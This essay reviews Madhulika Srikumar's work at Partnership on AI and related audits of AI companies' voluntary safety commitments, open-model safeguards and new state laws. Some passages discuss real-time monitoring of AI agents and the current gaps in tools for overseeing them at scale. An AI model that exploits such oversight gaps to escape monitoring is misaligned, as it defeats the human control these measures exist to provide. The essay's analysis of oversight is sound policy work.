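A company is accountable when outsiders can check what it did and impose consequences. Voluntary guidance rarely lets them do either. Srikumar has written about several weaknesses of such guidance, nearly always with co-authors, and she tends to treat them as practical problems for the field to solve.

### The limits named in 2024

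The fullest account is in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, which PAI published in July 2024 after an April workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. The paper lists 15 safeguards for open models and suggests who along the value chain should be responsible for each. One of its examples is non-consensual intimate imagery, such as fake nude pictures of real people.

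Someone who wants to make such pictures of a classmate could start with an image generator whose weights are public. The model provider can make this harder by screening the training data and building in a filter. A model adapter, who trains an existing model further for a particular purpose, can keep that filter or remove it. If the adapter uploads a version designed to undress people, the hosting service can take it down, though copies already downloaded will still work. An application developer who builds the model into a photo app can add tools that detect the images and let people report them. The social network where the pictures are posted can limit their spread.

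Any of these five can reduce the harm, but each can also argue that another was better placed to prevent it. Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" of such a complex chain. They also point out that events don't always follow this order. A user with the right skills could alter the model and run it on a home computer, where no hosting service or app developer could intervene.

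For monitoring misuse, the report gives model providers and app developers the main responsibility, with adapters and hosting services in support. Each company then knows what it could do, but the division doesn't settle who is at fault if they all leave the monitoring to someone else. Srikumar's PAI colleagues Pratt and Tanjaya found the same problem in 2025, when they asked who should document the effects of models after release. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, they call it "finger-pointing" and blame the lack of agreed responsibilities.

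The 2024 report also acknowledges that licences that ban harmful uses are hard to enforce and may push users towards models with fewer restrictions, which would leave the safest models with less use and investment. Similarly, any provider that adopts a costly safeguard alone may lose users to one that doesn't.

Srikumar and colleagues say that external evaluation needs "a mature ecosystem of skilled actors" to be truly effective. PAI had made external evaluation a baseline practice for frontier models the year before, so a company could follow the guidance and still get an inadequate evaluation because too few people knew how to do a good one.

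The authors also acknowledged that nobody had yet spelled out the risk thresholds that might weigh against releasing a model openly, though governments and companies had just made defining them a priority at the Seoul summit. Without a threshold, a company can publish alarming test results and still release the model without breaking a promise.

The report describes journalists and governments as outsiders who can investigate AI's effects on society, put pressure on companies and "drive regulatory reforms". This is the closest it comes to saying that the actors in the value chain won't regulate themselves. The report doesn't specify which reforms are needed, but it does distinguish two problems that policy should address. Product safety rules can help with reckless use by people who are misguided or uninformed. Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards will ignore those rules,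 so society also needs protection outside the model, such as better security at biological laboratories.

### Her later work on AI agents

Srikumar does not appear to have said directly whether voluntary guidance works. Her recent writing is mostly about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting through other software, and it gives only indirect evidence of her view.

In September 2025 Partnership on AI published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. Srikumar is listed first among its 13 authors, who include people from OpenAI and Microsoft. They argue for automated monitoring that can stop an agent or call in a person while the agent is still working. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, whether its actions are reversible, and how much freedom its design allows. The authors want "regulatory guidance" as well as technical research, and question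 whether market and policy incentives will support adoption.

Srikumar described this work in her own name in All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Impact Report*. She said it identified gaps in "technical methods, evaluation standards, and policy frameworks", and that the next step was to develop industry guidelines for monitoring agents. More guidelines are a striking response to a gap in policy, though they are what PAI can produce.

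Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) went further in a July opinion article, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, where they argue that regulators assume a capability that companies don't have. The EU AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but mature tools for watching large numbers of agents don't exist. A bank that uses agents to sign up customers would have to store an impractical amount of data if it logged every step. It would also have to pay for automated checks and for staff who can tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

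Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies monitor agents according to risk, so that one checking loan applications gets far more attention than one summarising meetings. They cite Anthropic, which reduced the extra computation required by one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running the more demanding analysis only on suspicious cases. The industry also needs a shared format for recording what agents do. Partnership on AI has since reported that the software frameworks for building agents don't consistently generate the records companies need. Srikumar and Nguyen say companies can start ranking their agents by risk without waiting for the shared format.

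Srikumar and Nguyen's article supports voluntary action in one respect, since a legal duty to oversee agents achieves little until someone has built the tools. But they also say engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor. If so, a company that doesn't want to spend the money has an obvious reason to rank its own agents as low-risk. Srikumar and Nguyen don't say who should check the ranking. They expect that companies that fail to act will eventually have to after a high-profile public failure.

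*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), which Srikumar signed with 19 others, compares law and reputation more directly. François, Péran and colleagues write that without stable regulation, "reputational risk often remains a key motivator" for safety measures. They say that regulation can enforce standards and spread good practice across an industry, and that making safety tools easier to use can also help. With so many authors, the text is weak evidence of what Srikumar would say alone.

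### Have companies done what they promised?

Reputation can motivate a company only if people can find out what it did. The most detailed attempt to find out is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

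The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others.

Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. That average is inflated because half of them made no audio or visual models and got full marks by default. The other half still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and some companies claimed more credit than they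 had earned. Salesforce cited its reward programme for security bugs, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, most signatories had published nothing to show that they were keeping this promise.

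These scores measure public evidence, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. The company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because it might have done the same things without them. Wang and colleagues see this uncertainty as a flaw in the commitments themselves.

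One of the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), there were 20 signatories by November 2025, and eight had not published one. The other 12 had, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave them low scores against 65 criteria for managing risk. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Their more serious criticism is that the wording is too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

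Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews what providers do after they release their models. Pratt and Tanjaya wrote it, not Srikumar. They read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 providers, from OpenAI and Google to DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI. They assessed four practices: sharing information on how people use models, supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. According to Smith, they broke these down into 19 processes.

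They found that the leading providers had made significant progress since 2025 on sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The remaining providers had made limited progress on reporting incidents and moderate progress on research and feedback. PAI's summary rates their progress on sharing usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. All these grades describe change, so a provider that used to publish nothing could make significant progress and still disclose little.

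The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers have also published no research on the risk of abuse to workers in their supply chains. PAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, since some of the companies fund it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is less encouraging about the overall trend, recording a fall in foundation model transparency in 2025 after an improvement the year before. Both findings can be true, because PAI looked only at what happens after release, while broader measures of transparency also cover areas such as training data and computing power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that obtaining some of the missing information will require "more aggressive policy interventions".

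### Do voluntary promises hold back law?

Some critics think voluntary promises can do harm even when companies keep them. A promise can delay legislation by making it look as though someone is already dealing with the problem. It can also weaken the legislation that follows, if lawmakers adopt standards the companies wrote for themselves.

Civil society groups and academics who attended the Bletchley summit said in a joint statement, AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*, that experience favoured "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures". They pointed to cars, aerospace and the life sciences as industries where safety rules had enabled innovation, and wrote that companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". One signatory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, had just helped to draft PAI's guidance, and evidently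 saw no contradiction in improving voluntary rules while demanding binding ones.

A later critique, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), argues that AI laboratories design their own commitments, choose how to evaluate themselves and revise the terms when they like. If one laboratory lowers its standards, competition gives the others a reason to follow. The paper rates voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six tests of governance, partly because no forum requires the laboratories to justify their decisions. The EU's AI Office has since begun to provide such a forum, but its power to do so comes from law.

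PAI itself has faced similar criticism. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from it in 2020, saying "we did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This was one member's experience, three years before the deployment guidance, and PAI may have become more effective since. But the complaint remains relevant because the guidance is meant to change what companies do.

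There is little evidence that voluntary commitments delay regulation. After the White House commitments, the Biden administration still issued an executive order later in 2023 that imposed binding requirements. The next administration revoked the order, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were never undone. A voluntary commitment can therefore outlast a binding rule, though this helps little if nobody checks whether companies keep it.

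The worry about weak standards is better supported. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds companies' own safety frameworks into its reporting requirements. If a framework is vague, a company can comply with the law while committing to little.

The usual reply is that legislators need to know what works before they can write a good rule. Morar and Trivedi (2023) make a version of this argument in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, even though they found the White House commitments vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They thought continuing consultation between companies and civil society could produce "more credible baselines" for American law, but they insisted that the country needed legislation as well.

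Srikumar's work on agents supports the reply to some extent, because a rule requiring companies to keep useful records of agents' actions will work better once engineers agree on what those records should contain. But legislators can learn from voluntary practice only if companies publish what they tried and how it went. Wang and colleagues therefore want each commitment to specify its goal and the evidence that would show success, to fit the company's role in the value chain, and to require public reporting, perhaps within six months. Morar and Trivedi would add independent audits and penalties that companies and civil society agree on.

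Such promises would be much stronger than the existing ones, but companies would have to volunteer for the penalties, and some won't, especially where disclosure could expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits. PAI's own researchers Pratt and Tanjaya accept that voluntary practice is not enough here. They write that policymakers have "a crucial role in mandating" documentation when the industry's incentives conflict with society's interests.

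### What state laws add

Three American states have begun to fill this gap for the largest developers. Under PAI's guidance, providers should report critical incidents, but they face no deadline or penalty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks, which eight of the Seoul signatories had failed to do voluntarily. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

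Legal duties don't guarantee that the public will learn more. Partnership on AI warns that recent legislation, like voluntary commitments, increasingly focuses on disclosure "behind closed doors". A confidential report may let a regulator act quickly, but it doesn't inform journalists, researchers or customers. The Illinois audits will also depend on skilled assessors, whom Srikumar and her co-authors found in short supply in 2024, and it is unclear whether there will be enough of them by 2028.
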